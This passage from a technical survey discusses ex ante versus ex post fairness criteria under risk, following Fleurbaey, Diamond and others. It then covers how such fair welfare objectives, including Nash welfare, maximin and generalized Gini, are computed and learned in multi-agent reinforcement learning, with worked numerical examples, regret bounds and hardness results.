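Fleurbaey singles out the generalized Gini objective because it respects agents' expected returns in more cases. Suppose Ann has 16 for certain, and Bob can have either 1.9 for certain or an even chance of 4 or 0. The gamble gives Bob a higher expected return, 2, and he stays behind Ann whatever happens. If the equal equivalent is computed with square roots, its expected value is 7.23 for the certain 1.9 and 6.5 for the gamble, so this criterion favors the option with the lower expected return for Bob. With Gini weights of ¾ on the lower return and ¼ on the higher, the scores are 5.43 and 5.5, so the Gini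 objective favors the gamble. Whenever the agents keep the same places in the ranking in every state, a Gini score gives the same result whether fairness is judged before or after chance has played out.

His theorem uses one number both to compare agents and to represent each agent's interests under risk. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2016), in *Fair management of social risk*, separate the two, so that people can differ in how cautious they are about their own well-being. They find that this narrows the group's choice of objective. If the group maximizes an expected utility and ranks riskless outcomes without regard to people's attitudes to risk, a stronger Pareto requirement leads to maximin under mild further assumptions.

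The expected equal equivalent also depends on whether agents have good and bad luck together. Suppose Ann and Bob each have an even chance of getting 4 or 0. If exactly one of them always gets 4, the expected equal equivalent is 1. If their outcomes are independent, it is 1.5, and if they always get the same amount, it is 2. Neither the ex ante score nor the usual ex post score changes across these cases, because each agent's own chances stay the same.

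Fleurbaey applies this to deadly hazards with the same expected number of victims. His criterion makes it most urgent to prevent a hazard that is certain to kill somebody and least urgent to prevent one that kills either everybody or nobody. Many people would reverse that order because they want above all to avoid a catastrophe. He attributes this preference to the fear that a catastrophe would also prevent later generations from existing. His model excludes that possibility by counting everyone from the start.

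### Overruling a unanimous preference

Ann and Bob each have an expected return of 2 under both Coin flip and Equal split. The Pareto principle, applied to expected returns, therefore requires the group to be indifferent between the two. Fleurbaey's criterion ranks Equal split higher, so it violates the principle.

Fleurbaey defends this by asking what the agents would want if they knew more. They are indifferent only because they do not know how the coin will land. If they knew, the winner would favour Coin flip and the loser would favour Equal split, so they would no longer agree. The evaluator already knows everything that matters to an impartial judgment, because the final returns under Coin flip will be 4 and 0 and the coin decides only which agent gets which. Fleurbaey therefore gives priority to what the worse-off agent would want with full information. Unlike the earlier problem of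 spurious unanimity, which arose from different beliefs, this argument applies even when everyone agrees on the probabilities.

The defence is harder to accept when the agents strictly prefer the risk. In an example from Mongin and Pivato's survey, one prospect gives returns of (9, 81) or (81, 9) with equal probability, and another gives (25, 64) or (64, 25) with equal probability. Both agents prefer the first, because they expect 45 from it and 44.5 from the second. But the sum of the square roots of their returns is always 12 for the first and 13 for the second, so an ex post criterion that uses this sum ranks the second higher.

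Health insurance raises the same issue. If a person's utility is the logarithm of health times consumption, poor health doesn't change how much an extra euro is worth to them, so nobody wants to insure against illness. Those who fall ill still end up worse off, and a planner who dislikes inequality and judges outcomes ex post would compensate them at the others' expense.

Fleurbaey argues that people who accept a risk are responsible at most for choosing the gamble, not for their luck, so their choice doesn't mean they should bear the result. He seems right about luck, but this doesn't explain why a planner may forbid a gamble that everybody wants.

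### When one agent gambles alone

Fleurbaey considers another challenge more serious. Suppose a choice exposes some agents to the same risk, while everyone else has a fixed return that the choice does not affect. It seems natural to judge the choice by the exposed agents' expected return. This principle, which he calls Pareto for subgroup equal risk, avoids his own objection to the full Pareto principle, because those who take the risk will all win or all lose.

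The principle nevertheless rules out any aversion to inequality. His proof compares three prospects, shown here with a small bonus or cost of 0.01.

| Prospect | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Ann gambles | (4.01, 2) | (0.01, 2) |
| Both gamble | (2.99, 2.99) | (0.99, 0.99) |

Under "Ann gambles", only Ann faces risk, and her expected return is 2.01 instead of 2, so the principle ranks "Ann gambles" above "Safe". Under "Both gamble", the two agents face the same risk and expect 1.99 each, so "Safe" ranks above "Both gamble". "Ann gambles" therefore ranks above "Both gamble".

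Judged by the sum of square roots, "Both gamble" is better than "Ann gambles" whichever way the coin lands. After heads, "Ann gambles" gives (4.01, 2) and "Both gamble" gives (2.99, 2.99). The totals are almost the same, but "Both gamble" is equal, so it scores 3.46 against 3.42. After tails, "Both gamble" gives (0.99, 0.99), which scores 1.99, and "Ann gambles" gives (0.01, 2), which scores 1.51. Dominance therefore ranks "Both gamble" at least as high as "Ann gambles", which contradicts the earlier conclusion. With a weaker aversion to inequality, a smaller bonus produces the same contradiction, because the totals come closer together while the gap between Ann and Bob remains.

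Fleurbaey's Theorem 4 is the general result that dominance and the subgroup principle together require the group to rank options by a weighted sum of expected returns. With two agents, suppose Bob's return is fixed. Any gamble by Ann must then be as good as getting her expected return for certain, so the equal equivalent must be linear in Ann's return. By the same reasoning, it must be linear in Bob's. A formula that meets both conditions could still include the product of the two returns. But when both agents get x, the equal equivalent must be x, so the formula can't include the product, which would add a term in x².

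The result is stronger than Harsanyi's in that it does not assume that the group maximizes an expected utility. Mongin and Pivato (2015), in *Ranking multidimensional alternatives and uncertain prospects*, reach a similar conclusion. They assume dominance, along with a form of the Pareto principle and a ranking of outcomes that does not change with the state of the world, and derive both expected utility and a weighted sum. Weakening Harsanyi's axioms of rational choice therefore does little to make room for equality unless one also weakens the Pareto principle.

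Fleurbaey prefers to give up the subgroup principle. In real life, the people who clearly face no risk are the dead, and according to the argument for separability, we should ignore their utilities. He thinks that considering them here is less strange than it sounds. A Gini criterion discourages later generations only from risks that could leave them worse off than their ancestors, much as principles of sustainability do.

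The same holds for Ann and Bob. With Gini weights of ¾ and ¼, "Ann gambles" scores 1.5 and "Safe" scores 2, because Ann's gain would put her ahead of Bob, where extra return counts for less. If Bob had 5 instead, Ann would always be behind him, and her gamble would count as an improvement. Bob's return therefore provides some information about the final distribution that Ann ignores when she considers only her own prospects. Separability rules out this dependence on unaffected agents, but here it arises even for the expected equal equivalent of a sum of square roots.

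Fleurbaey also distinguishes ranking prospects from deciding what to permit. Under a given criterion, the inequality from a gamble may be regrettable, yet allowing the gamble may still be better if the realistic alternative is equality at a much lower level.

### Compromises

None of the four scores ranks both Coin flip above Fixed winner, as Diamond does, and Equal split above Coin flip, as the ex post view does. Some economists have therefore combined the two approaches. A simple version takes a weighted average of an ex ante and an ex post Gini score. Weights of ¾ and ¼ give the following results.

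| Prospect | Gini of expected returns | Expected Gini | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed winner | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Coin flip | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Equal split | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Shared luck | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Ben-Porath, Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed a different method in 1997. It uses a collection of weightings, each of which assigns a weight to every agent in every state. A prospect's score is its lowest weighted average under any weighting in the collection. With a collection of four weightings from Mongin and Pivato's survey, the prospects above score 1.2, 1.6, 2 and 2, the same order as in the table. Mongin and Pivato find it unclear how a designer should choose the collection or what the weights mean. Thibault Gajdos and Eric Maurin considered the method too specific and gave axioms for a broader class of compromises.

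Fleurbaey objects that such combinations add up the drawbacks of their parts. The average Gini score does violate dominance. Suppose tossing the coin reduces the item's value from 4 to 3. Coin flip then scores 1.125, more than the 1 for Fixed winner, even though one agent ends up with 3 instead of 4 and the other gets nothing either way. The score also violates the full Pareto principle by ranking Equal split above Coin flip.

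The objection is weaker for someone who agrees with Diamond. A continuous criterion that ranks the coin toss strictly higher will still rank it higher after some small loss, so it violates dominance. Fleurbaey avoids the conflict by assuming that the returns already include the value of a fair chance. If they don't, two identical lists of realized returns may not be equally good, and applying dominance to those lists ignores the value of a fair chance.

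### The same choice in machine learning

Machine learning researchers have their own names for the two orders of operations. With u as the group objective, they are

scalarized expected return: u(E[R₁], …, E[Rₙ])

expected scalarized return: E[u(R₁, …, Rₙ)].

To scalarize a list of numbers is to turn it into one number. The scalarized expected return is the ex ante criterion, and the expected scalarized return is the ex post one. Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2019) discuss both in *Multi-objective multi-agent decision making*. They consider agents with several goals, such as saving money and time, but the formulas are the same when the numbers are different agents' returns. By then, most research on planning and reinforcement learning with several goals had used the ex ante criterion, while most game theory on the subject had used the ex post one. Mandal and Gan's theorem about Nash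 welfare, discussed earlier, concerns the ex ante version because it multiplies expected returns.

The choice affects which policies score best. Suppose one policy always gives the item to Ann and another always gives it to Bob. Each scores 2 under the ex ante sum of square roots, while choosing between them at random scores 2.83. Under any expected scalarized return, a random choice between two policies scores the average of their scores, so it can never beat both. A designer who wants Diamond's coin flip therefore can't rely on training with an ex post objective to produce it.

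For positive returns, the product, the geometric mean and the sum of logarithms are interchangeable forms of Nash welfare when no chance is involved. Under risk, ex post objectives based on these forms can rank the same options differently. The table compares an even chance of (9, 9) or (1, 1), which gives each agent an expected return of 5, with two certain outcomes.

| Ex post objective | Even chance of (9, 9) or (1, 1) | (4, 4) for certain | (6, 6) for certain | Ranking |
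|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected product | 41 | 16 | 36 | Gamble, then 6 each, then 4 each |
| Expected geometric mean | 5 | 4 | 6 | 6 each, then gamble, then 4 each |
| Expected sum of logarithms | 2.20 | 2.77 | 3.58 | 6 each, then 4 each, then gamble |

Both agents receive the same reward in every outcome in the table, so the objectives disagree only about risk. The product ranks the gamble above 6 each, although both agents would prefer 6 each. The logarithms rank the gamble below 4 each, although both agents would prefer the gamble. Only the geometric mean matches the agents' expected returns, because it is the equal equivalent for Nash welfare. A designer who chooses an ex post objective can avoid both errors by converting each episode's score into its equal equivalent before averaging. An ex ante objective doesn't have this problem, because the designer transforms a single final number,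 which leaves the order of the options unchanged.

### One episode or many

Rădulescu and colleagues recommend the scalarized expected return if the user will run the policy many times and cares about the average result, and the expected scalarized return if the result of a single run matters. A patient who will have a treatment once needs the second formula. A commuter with a monthly travel budget can use the first, but one who must not be late on any day needs the second, even though the journey repeats.

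With several agents, it also matters whether the same individuals return in each episode. Suppose Ann and Bob play Coin flip every day and care only about their totals. After one day, one of them has everything. After two days, there is a 50% chance that their totals are equal. Applying the expected equal equivalent to their totals and dividing by the number of days gives 1 for one day, 1.5 for two and 1.94 for ten, approaching 2, the score for Equal split. An ex ante criterion applied to one day is therefore a good approximation for a long series if a good day can make up for a bad one, but not if a return of 0 means a missed organ transplant.

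If different people take part each day, nobody receives the average. This can be hard to see in training logs, which usually record the mean return for each role, such as agent 1 and agent 2. Both roles average 2 under Coin flip, so Jain's index of the mean returns is 1, its value for perfect equality. The index is always 0.5 when computed separately for each episode. Reporting only the index of the mean returns would make Coin flip look as equal as Equal split.

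New participants also change the evaluation of Shared luck. Suppose thousands of pairs each go through one episode, with a separate coin for each pair. Under Fixed winner, Coin flip and Shared luck, about half of all the people end up with 4 and half with 0. If inequality matters across the whole population, the expected equal equivalent is therefore close to 1 for all three and 2 for Equal split. The expected sum of square roots ranked them the same way for a single pair. Fleurbaey's complaint that this sum penalizes risk without inequality holds only if the two people in an episode are the whole group. A designer who computes an equal equivalent separately for each episode implicitly assumes that inequality between people in different episodes doesn't matter.

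Averaging over training episodes can be unfair even by the ex ante standard if an agent's chances in training differ from its chances in deployment. Suppose the robot that starts nearest to an item always gets it, and the simulator assigns starting positions at random. Each robot's expected return in training is 2. If the owner then installs each robot in a fixed place, one of them will win every time, so Coin flip in training becomes Fixed winner in deployment. Only the simulator randomized the starting positions, so the losing robot's customers had no chance of being served. The designer can compute expected returns separately for each starting position, or the owner can rotate the robots.

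## What non-additive objectives cost to compute and learn

An ordinary single-agent algorithm can maximize the plain sum. Expectations add up even when the agents' luck is linked, so a designer can give the algorithm the group's total reward at each step. The algorithm can then use the Bellman equation,

V(s) = max over actions a of [r₁(s, a) + … + rₙ(s, a) + γ × expected V(next state)],

where V(s) is the highest expected total that the group can still collect from state s. One number per state is enough. Rewards the agents have already received don't appear, because they add the same amount to every option. There is always an optimal policy that takes the same action whenever it is in the same state. All of this stays true if each agent's reward has a fixed weight.

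Other objectives lose some or all of these advantages, depending on whether the designer applies the objective to the agents' expected returns or to the returns they actually receive. Suppose a controller's first step gives each of two agents a reward of 1. The controller then chooses among three actions that add (8, 0), (3, 3) or (0, 8), so the returns are (9, 1), (4, 4) or (1, 9). These returns match the scores in a small example from *AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026).

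| Policy | Expected returns | Expected sum | Product of expected returns (ex ante) | Expected product (ex post) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first action | (9, 1) | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Always the second action | (4, 4) | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| First or third, by coin flip | (5, 5) | 10 | 25 | 9 |

A coin flip maximises the ex ante product, though maximising the sum never requires randomising. The ex post product is highest for the second action, which no weighted sum would select.

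### Ex ante objectives as convex programs

An ex ante objective is easier to work with if we describe a policy by its occupancy measure d(s, a), the expected discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s. Agent i's expected return is the sum of d(s, a) × rᵢ(s, a) over all states and actions, so it is linear in d.

The numbers d(s, a) can't be negative, and the total visits to each state must equal the expected starts there plus the discounted arrivals under the environment's transitions. These linear conditions define a convex set with flat sides (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021, *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*). Dividing d(s, a) by the total visits to s recovers the policy.

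A concave function of the expected returns is therefore a concave function of d, and maximizing it over this set is a convex program. Every local optimum of such a program is global, and standard solvers can find one in time polynomial in the number of states and actions. The logarithm of Nash welfare is concave in the expected returns, so Nash welfare can be maximized this way. Maximin can be written as a linear program that maximizes z subject to every agent's expected return being at least z.

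The generalized Gini objective looks worse. The planning step in Mandal and Gan's learning algorithm uses one constraint for each of the n! orders in which the agents can rank, so its running time grows faster than exponentially with n. But a designer who knows the environment can avoid listing the orders. With weights 3, 2 and 1, the Gini score is the lowest return, plus the sum of the two lowest, plus the total. For (4, 15, 0) that is 0 + 4 + 19 = 23. The sum of the k lowest returns equals the maximum over t of

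kt − Σᵢ max(t − Rᵢ, 0),

which a linear program can express with about n² extra constraints in all.

### What fixed weights can and cannot do

Defenders of the sum can reasonably reply that if the achievable outcomes form a convex set, every efficient outcome maximizes some weighted sum. An outcome is efficient if no policy gives one agent more without giving another less. *Stochastic Approximation in convex multiobjective optimization* (2023) restates this standard theorem. Geometrically, a flat surface touches the set at the efficient point, and its tilt gives the weights. *Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control* (2024) applies the theorem to reinforcement learning, where the expected returns form a convex set if policies may choose actions at random.

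So any efficient policy that an ex ante Nash or maximin objective selects also maximizes some weighted sum of expected returns. This is consistent with the earlier proof that no positive weights select (4, 4) from (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), because a coin flip between the first two gives expected returns of (5, 5), which makes (4, 4) inefficient. If policies can't randomize, (4, 4) is efficient, but no such weights select it. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) illustrates this failure for deterministic policies.

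The theorem supports the plain sum less than it supports weighted sums in general, because the weights may be unequal. The designer also doesn't know the weights in advance. At the Nash optimum, agent i's weight is 1 divided by its return at that optimum, so the designer has to solve the problem to learn the weights, and they change when the environment changes. An ex ante fair objective is in effect a rule for choosing the weights separately in each environment.

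Even with the right weights, maximizing the weighted sum may not produce the intended outcome. In the example above, the weights at (5, 5) are equal, but (9, 1), (1, 9) and every mixture of the two also sum to 10, so an algorithm that maximizes the sum can stop at any of them.

Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024), in *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, show the same problem for maximin. They prove that the highest attainable minimum equals the best weighted sum under the least favourable weights. In their example, three actions give two agents rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) at every step. The least favourable weights are ½ and ½, so the best weighted sum and the highest attainable minimum are both 1.5 per step. But an algorithm that trains on those weights can settle on always taking the first action, which leaves the second agent with nothing. Both agents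 get 1.5 only if the first two actions are mixed evenly.

Park and colleagues break the tie with a small bonus for randomness. At a bonus strength of 0.5, the policy takes each of the first two actions about 42% of the time and wastes 16% on the third. At 0.1, it takes each of the first two 49.8% of the time.

### Weights that move during training

An algorithm can adjust the weights as it learns. If G is the ex ante objective and R̄ᵢ is agent i's expected return, the chain rule gives

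gradient of G = w₁ × gradient of R̄₁ + … + wₙ × gradient of R̄ₙ,

where wᵢ is the rate at which G rises with R̄ᵢ. Each update is therefore an ordinary update for a weighted sum, with weights that depend on the current returns. At expected returns of (9, 1), they are as follows.

| Objective | Weight on agent 1 | Weight on agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of square roots | 0.17 | 0.5 |
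| Sum of logarithms (Nash welfare) | 0.11 | 1 |
| Generalized Gini, weights 2 and 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Maximin | 0 | 1 |

Zahavy and colleagues turn this idea into a procedure that alternates between two steps. It sets the rewards from the average behaviour so far, then uses any standard algorithm to learn a policy for those rewards. With Nash welfare and the three actions above, suppose the first policy yields (9, 1). Under the new weights of 1/9 and 1, the three actions score 2, 4.4 and 9.1, so the next policy takes the third action and the average becomes (5, 5). After that, the policies keep switching which agent they favour, and the average settles at (5, 5) although no single policy is fair. The designer deploys the average, for example by drawing one of the learned policies at random for each episode.

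*Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that even a method that constrains some returns amounts in practice to a weighted sum "with dynamically tuned weights".

Estimating the weights from sampled returns introduces a bias that the sum doesn't have. Suppose an agent's return is 1 or 3 with equal probability. Its expected return is 2, so its Nash weight should be ½. But if the algorithm computes the weight from one episode, it gets 1 or ⅓, which average 0.67. Using the mean return of two episodes reduces the average weight to 0.58, and using four reduces it to 0.54. The average is always too high, which favours this agent over one whose return doesn't vary.

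Ganesh and Aggarwal (2026), in *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, show that the usual remedy, a large batch of episodes for every update, takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ samples to get within ε of the best score. Ordinary reinforcement learning takes on the order of 1/ε², so halving the error multiplies the number of samples by 16 instead of 4.

Their own method mostly draws small batches and occasionally a large one, scaling up the large batch's correction to compensate for its rarity. With a largest batch of 1,024 episodes, it needs about ten episodes on average to get the same expected weight as the full batch. This brings the number of samples required back to 1/ε². For smooth enough objectives, they prove that even the simple estimate achieves this rate, because its error is inversely proportional to the batch size, as in the example above. The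 α-fair family is smooth enough as long as every agent's return stays above some positive level. For these objectives, the number of samples needed for ex ante fairness therefore grows with accuracy no faster than it does for the sum, though the constants get worse as any agent's return approaches zero.

### Why the past matters to an ex post objective

If the first step in the opening example gives (2, 0) instead of (1, 1), the three actions lead to (10, 0), (5, 3) and (2, 8), with products of 0, 15 and 16. The third action is now best, although the state and the available actions are the same. Kim, Suh and colleagues make the same change in their example and find that the best action switches in the same way.

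When the objective is the product of the agents' total rewards, the best way to continue depends on what they have already received, so a value function of the state alone can't identify it. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2025) compares two ways of continuing, one worth (1, 1) and the other (10, 0). Considered alone, the first has the higher product. But if the agents have already received (0, 10), the totals are (1, 11) and (10, 10), and the second has a much higher product.

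Separability across agents doesn't make an objective additive over time. The sum of the square roots of agents' total rewards has a separate term for each agent, but each term can't be split into a sum over time steps. An agent that receives 4 and then 5 contributes √9 = 3, whereas adding the square roots of the two rewards would give about 4.24.

Fan and colleagues show how much a policy can lose by ignoring the past. In their example, one of n users, chosen at random, first receives a reward of 1. The policy then chooses one user to leave out and gives everyone else 1. A policy that uses the history can leave out the user who was already rewarded, so everyone ends with 1 and the geometric mean is 1. A policy that depends only on the current state picks that user with probability 1/n. Otherwise the user it leaves out ends with 0, which makes the geometric mean 0, so its expected score is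 1/n. Under the ex ante criterion, this second policy does as well as the first if it chooses at random, because each user then expects 1/n + (n − 1)/n = 1.

The Bellman equation works again if the state includes the running totals R = (R₁, …, Rₙ) and the number of steps left, t. Peng and colleagues use

V(s, R, t) = max over a of expected V(next state, R + r(s, a), t − 1),

with V(s, R, 0) = G(R) at the end (discounting is left out here). Kim, Suh and colleagues convert this into a reward for each step, G(R + r) − G(R), the amount by which the step raises the objective. These increments add up exactly to G of the final returns. In the earlier case where agent 1 receives 5 and then agent 2 receives 5, the increments in the product are 0 and 25. A designer can therefore train on Nash welfare with a step-by-step reward after all, provided the policy can see the running totals.

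This reward lets standard algorithms learn ex post objectives from a fixed dataset, as *FairDICE* did for ex ante objectives. *AETDICE* also handles objectives that transform returns both before and after the expectation. A compromise that averages an ex ante score and an ex post score fits this form if the ex post score is smooth.

### Dividing indivisible goods

Adding running totals to the state makes the problem correct but much larger, and Fan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid the difficulty in general. They start from a known hard problem in which a planner must divide m indivisible items among n users to maximize Nash welfare. User i values item j at uᵢⱼ and values a set of items at the sum of their individual values. They turn this problem into a reinforcement learning problem with one state per item. In state j, the controller has n actions. Action i gives the item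 to user i, for a reward of uᵢⱼ, and the environment moves to item j + 1. The product of the users' returns equals the Nash welfare of the division.

A policy close to optimal would therefore give a division close to optimal. But approximating the best division to within a certain constant factor is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do it unless P = NP. The environment is deterministic and has only m states. Maximizing the sum in it is trivial, since each item goes to whoever values it most.

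Like Nash welfare, several other non-additive objectives can be hard to maximize. Suppose two users both value three items at 3, 5 and 8. The total is 16 however the controller divides them, but the product is highest, at 64, when one user gets the 8 and the other gets the 3 and the 5. This even split is also best under maximin, the sum of square roots and any Gini objective with unequal weights. Finding an even split of many large numbers is the partition problem, which is NP-hard to solve exactly.

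The ex ante version of the same task is easy because chances can be divided even when items can't. The controller can split the chance of receiving each item in any proportion, so it only has to solve a convex program. But a designer can use this version only if they accept Diamond's view that a fair chance counts.

### Two algorithms for ex post objectives

Fan and colleagues' algorithm, Welfare Q-Learning, is a heuristic. Ordinary Q-learning keeps a table with one number for each state and action, an estimate of future reward. Welfare Q-Learning keeps a list of n numbers, one per user. To choose an action, it adds each action's list to the rewards users have already received and picks the action whose totals give the highest welfare. But when it updates the table, it ignores those past rewards and assumes the next action will be the one with the highest welfare from future rewards alone.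 The table can therefore estimate rewards for a course of action that the algorithm won't follow, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm isn't guaranteed to be optimal.

The proof that the table converges also has a gap. It relies on a lemma that two similar tables stay at least as similar after an update. Suppose one table lists (9, 1.01) and (1, 9) for two actions, and another lists (9, 1) and (1.01, 9). No entry differs by more than 0.01. But maximising the product selects (9, 1.01) from the first table and (1.01, 9) from the second, whose entries differ by almost 8. The lemma fails whenever two actions nearly tie in welfare but favour different users.

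Peng and colleagues give up some speed for a guarantee. Their algorithm, Reward-Aware Value Iteration, rounds each running total down to a multiple of a grid size g, then works backwards from the last step with the extended Bellman equation. For S states, A actions, n users and T steps with rewards of at most 1, the running time is of order

S² × A × (T/g)ⁿ.

This avoids listing every possible history (up to Sᵀ of them), but the number of combinations of running totals grows exponentially with the number of users. With 100 steps and a grid size of 1, there are up to 10,000 combinations for two users and 10 billion for five. The algorithm is consistent with Fan and colleagues' hardness result because that result allows the number of users to grow, whereas a close approximation is tractable when the number is fixed.

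Guaranteeing a total error of at most ε requires a grid fine enough that rounding barely changes the objective, so steeper objectives take more computation. Nash welfare is very steep near zero. If four users have 1 each, raising a fifth from 0 to 0.00001 raises the geometric mean from 0 to 0.1. Peng and colleagues' worked example instead uses the sum of ln(R + 1), whose slope never exceeds 1 for any user. As discussed earlier, adding a constant also changes which options rank higher. Their experiments use a constant of 10⁻⁸, which stays close to Nash welfare but makes the slope at zero 100 million, so the guarantee would need an impractically fine grid.

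The algorithm still did well with a grid size of 1. In a simulated taxi service with a separate queue of passengers for each user, it reached a geometric mean of 7.56 with two queues, against 5.34 for Welfare Q-Learning. With five queues, the scores were 2.31 and 1.18. However, a policy that alternated between two queues achieved a higher lowest return than the algorithm, 4.07 against 3.00. A graphics processor ran the calculations about 560 times as fast as an ordinary processor. This helps with five users, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of users and would soon outgrow the speedup.

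### Is Nash welfare exponentially hard to learn?

The running times above assume that the algorithm knows the environment. When it has to learn by trial and error, researchers often measure the cost by regret, the gap between the best policy's score and the score of the policy in use, summed over all episodes. Mandal and Gan bound the regret for three ex ante objectives, with n agents, S states, A actions, H steps per episode and T episodes. The bounds here omit constants and logarithmic factors.

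| Objective | Regret their algorithm guarantees | Regret no algorithm can avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Nash welfare (product) | n × Hⁿ⁺¹ × S√(AT) | n × (H/2)ⁿ × √(SAT) |
| Maximin | H² × S√(AT) | √(HSAT) |
| Generalized Gini | H² × S√(AT) | √(HSAT) |

The guarantee for Nash welfare is exponentially larger because the objective itself can be exponentially larger. The product can reach Hⁿ, while the lowest return and the Gini score (with weights that add up to 1) are at most H. Dividing each guarantee by its objective's maximum leaves nHS√(AT) for Nash welfare and HS√(AT) for the other two, so on this scale Nash welfare is worse by a factor of n.

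The lower bound depends on units too. In the environment used to prove it, all the agents have the same expected return, which is slightly more than H/2 if the learner finds the one good action and about H/2 otherwise. Learning to help one agent is therefore the same task as learning to help all of them. If the two possible returns are 5.5 and 5, the product of the agents' returns differs by 5.25 for two agents, about 1,900 for five and about 15.6 million for ten, while the geometric mean differs by 0.5 in every case.

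Switching to the geometric mean removes this artefact, but learning then takes many more rounds as the number of agents grows. Zhang, Deo-Campo Vuong and Luo (2024), in *No-Regret Learning for Fair Multi-Agent Social Welfare Optimization*, study the one-state case, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several actions and sees each agent's reward for that action only. They prove that with n agents and T rounds, regret measured in the geometric mean must grow as T^((n−1)/n), and they give an algorithm that matches this rate. Leaving out constants, reducing average regret to 0.1 per round takes about 100 rounds with two agents and 100,000 with five. Regret measured in the product grows only as √T.

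This is because the geometric mean is steep near zero, so when an agent has almost nothing, a tiny error in estimating its reward changes the mean a lot. Such errors barely change the product here because rewards are at most 1. With ten agents who can get at most ½ each, the best product is about 0.001, so even a learner that always fails loses at most about 0.001 per round. *An Efficient Algorithm for Fair Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandit with Low Regret* (2022) notes that regret per round cannot exceed the best product. Measuring regret with the product therefore overstates the learner's losses when returns are above 1 and understates them when returns are below 1.

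The problem disappears if the learner sees after each round what every action would have given every agent. With this information, Zhang and colleagues achieve regret of order √T, with no dependence on the number of agents, for Nash welfare and a broad class of other objectives. A designer may be able to get this information from a simulator that can replay a decision, as in the wildfire benchmark.

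Mandal and Gan also find that maximin becomes easier if the same agents take part in every episode and care only about their total rewards. An agent's high reward in one episode can then make up for a low reward in another, and the regret bound falls by a factor of H. Their algorithm for this case also uses moving weights. One learner adjusts the weights against the controller while the controller learns to maximize the weighted reward.

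### One set of policies for a whole family of objectives

A designer who hasn't decided how much priority to give the worse off may not need a separate training run for every candidate objective. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) shows that a small portfolio of policies can cover all the generalized means, from maximin through Nash welfare to the plain sum. For every exponent p, the portfolio contains a policy that achieves at least a chosen fraction of the best possible score, such as 90%. The method works for ex ante and ex post objectives.

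The algorithm starts at a p low enough that its best policy is also good enough for maximin. For five agents and 90%, this is about −15. It then looks for the next p up to which this policy is still good enough, trains a new policy there, and repeats until it reaches p = 1, the plain sum. The number of policies is at most of order

ln κ / ln(1/fraction),

where κ is the largest possible reward divided by the smallest. This doesn't depend on the number of agents, but it requires every reward to be positive.

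In a simulation of disaster aid for 12 groups of neighbourhoods, two policies were enough to achieve at least 90% of the best score for every p, and four were enough for 99.8%. With data from an Indian maternal health programme that chooses which women receive a call from a health worker, a single policy achieved 92% and seven reached 100% after rounding. Finding those seven took 69 rounds of optimization, while a heuristic achieved 99% with seven rounds.

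Each round requires solving the problem for one value of p, which for an ex post objective can be the hard problem that Fan and colleagues describe. In the experiments, this took little computation because each round only chose among policies trained beforehand. The portfolio therefore saves the designer from picking p in advance, but not from the computation needed to optimize a non-additive objective.

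### When the agents learn separately

In the results so far, one controller chooses every action and sees every reward. Mandal and Gan extend their results to n agents with A actions each by treating every combination of actions as a single action. There are Aⁿ combinations (7,776 for five agents with six actions each), and both running time and regret grow exponentially with n. They also grow exponentially for a central learner that maximizes the plain sum, so the growth comes from controlling many agents at once, not from fairness.

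Having each agent maximize only its own term of the objective doesn't avoid the problem. In a separable ex ante objective, agent i's term is f(R̄ᵢ) with f increasing, so an agent that maximizes it also maximizes its own expected return, as a selfish agent would. In the prisoner's dilemma, taking square roots changes an agent's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 to 2.24, 1.73, 1 and 0, and defecting is still better whatever the other agent does. The transform affects cooperation only if agents also respond to each other's terms.

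They can do so during training through a shared reward, w₁r₁ + … + wₙrₙ, with the moving weights described above. Because the sum of square roots is separable, an agent with an expected return of 9 can compute its own weight, 1/6, without seeing any other agent's return. It multiplies its reward by that weight and reports the result to a central program, which adds up the reports and sends everyone the total. Under a Gini objective, an agent's weight depends on its rank, so the program has to collect and sort all the returns. In both cases, the same individual rewards produce a different shared reward as the weights move, which adds to the instability agents already face because their teammates are learning too.

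An ex post objective also requires agents to have information about one another's running totals after training. Suppose a robot can pass an item worth 3 to one of two teammates, whose totals are 1 and 6. Under the sum of square roots, helping the first raises the score by 1 and helping the second raises it by 0.55. A robot that can't see the totals can only guess which teammate to help. Under a Gini objective, it may need every agent's total, not only these two.

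Separate agents also have trouble coordinating random choices. Suppose two robots each decide whether to go for an item worth 4. If exactly one goes, it gets the item, and otherwise neither gets anything. A central controller can flip a coin to choose which robot goes, giving each an expected return of 2. If the robots randomize independently, they maximize Nash welfare by each going half the time. In half of all episodes, they then both go or both stay back, so each has an expected return of 1.

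This restriction doesn't lower the maximum plain sum, since always sending the same robot still gives 4. For the ex ante fair objective, the restriction removes the convexity that made the problem easy, because the robots can achieve returns of (4, 0) and (0, 4) but not the midpoint, (2, 2). The designer can make (2, 2) achievable again by giving both robots the same random number before each episode.

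## How much total reward fair objectives give up in trained teams

Besides the extra computation, a fair objective can cost total reward, because the policy it ranks first may not have the highest sum. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011), in *The Price of Fairness*, express this cost as a share of the highest total:

price of fairness = (highest total − total under the fair objective) / highest total.

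If (10, 0) and (4, 4) are the only options, a designer who chooses (4, 4) pays a price of 20%.

### What theory allows

Bertsimas and colleagues prove limits on the price for Nash welfare, which they call proportional fairness, and for maximin. With n agents, the price is at most

1 − (2√n − 1)/n for Nash welfare, and

1 − 4n/(n + 1)² for maximin.

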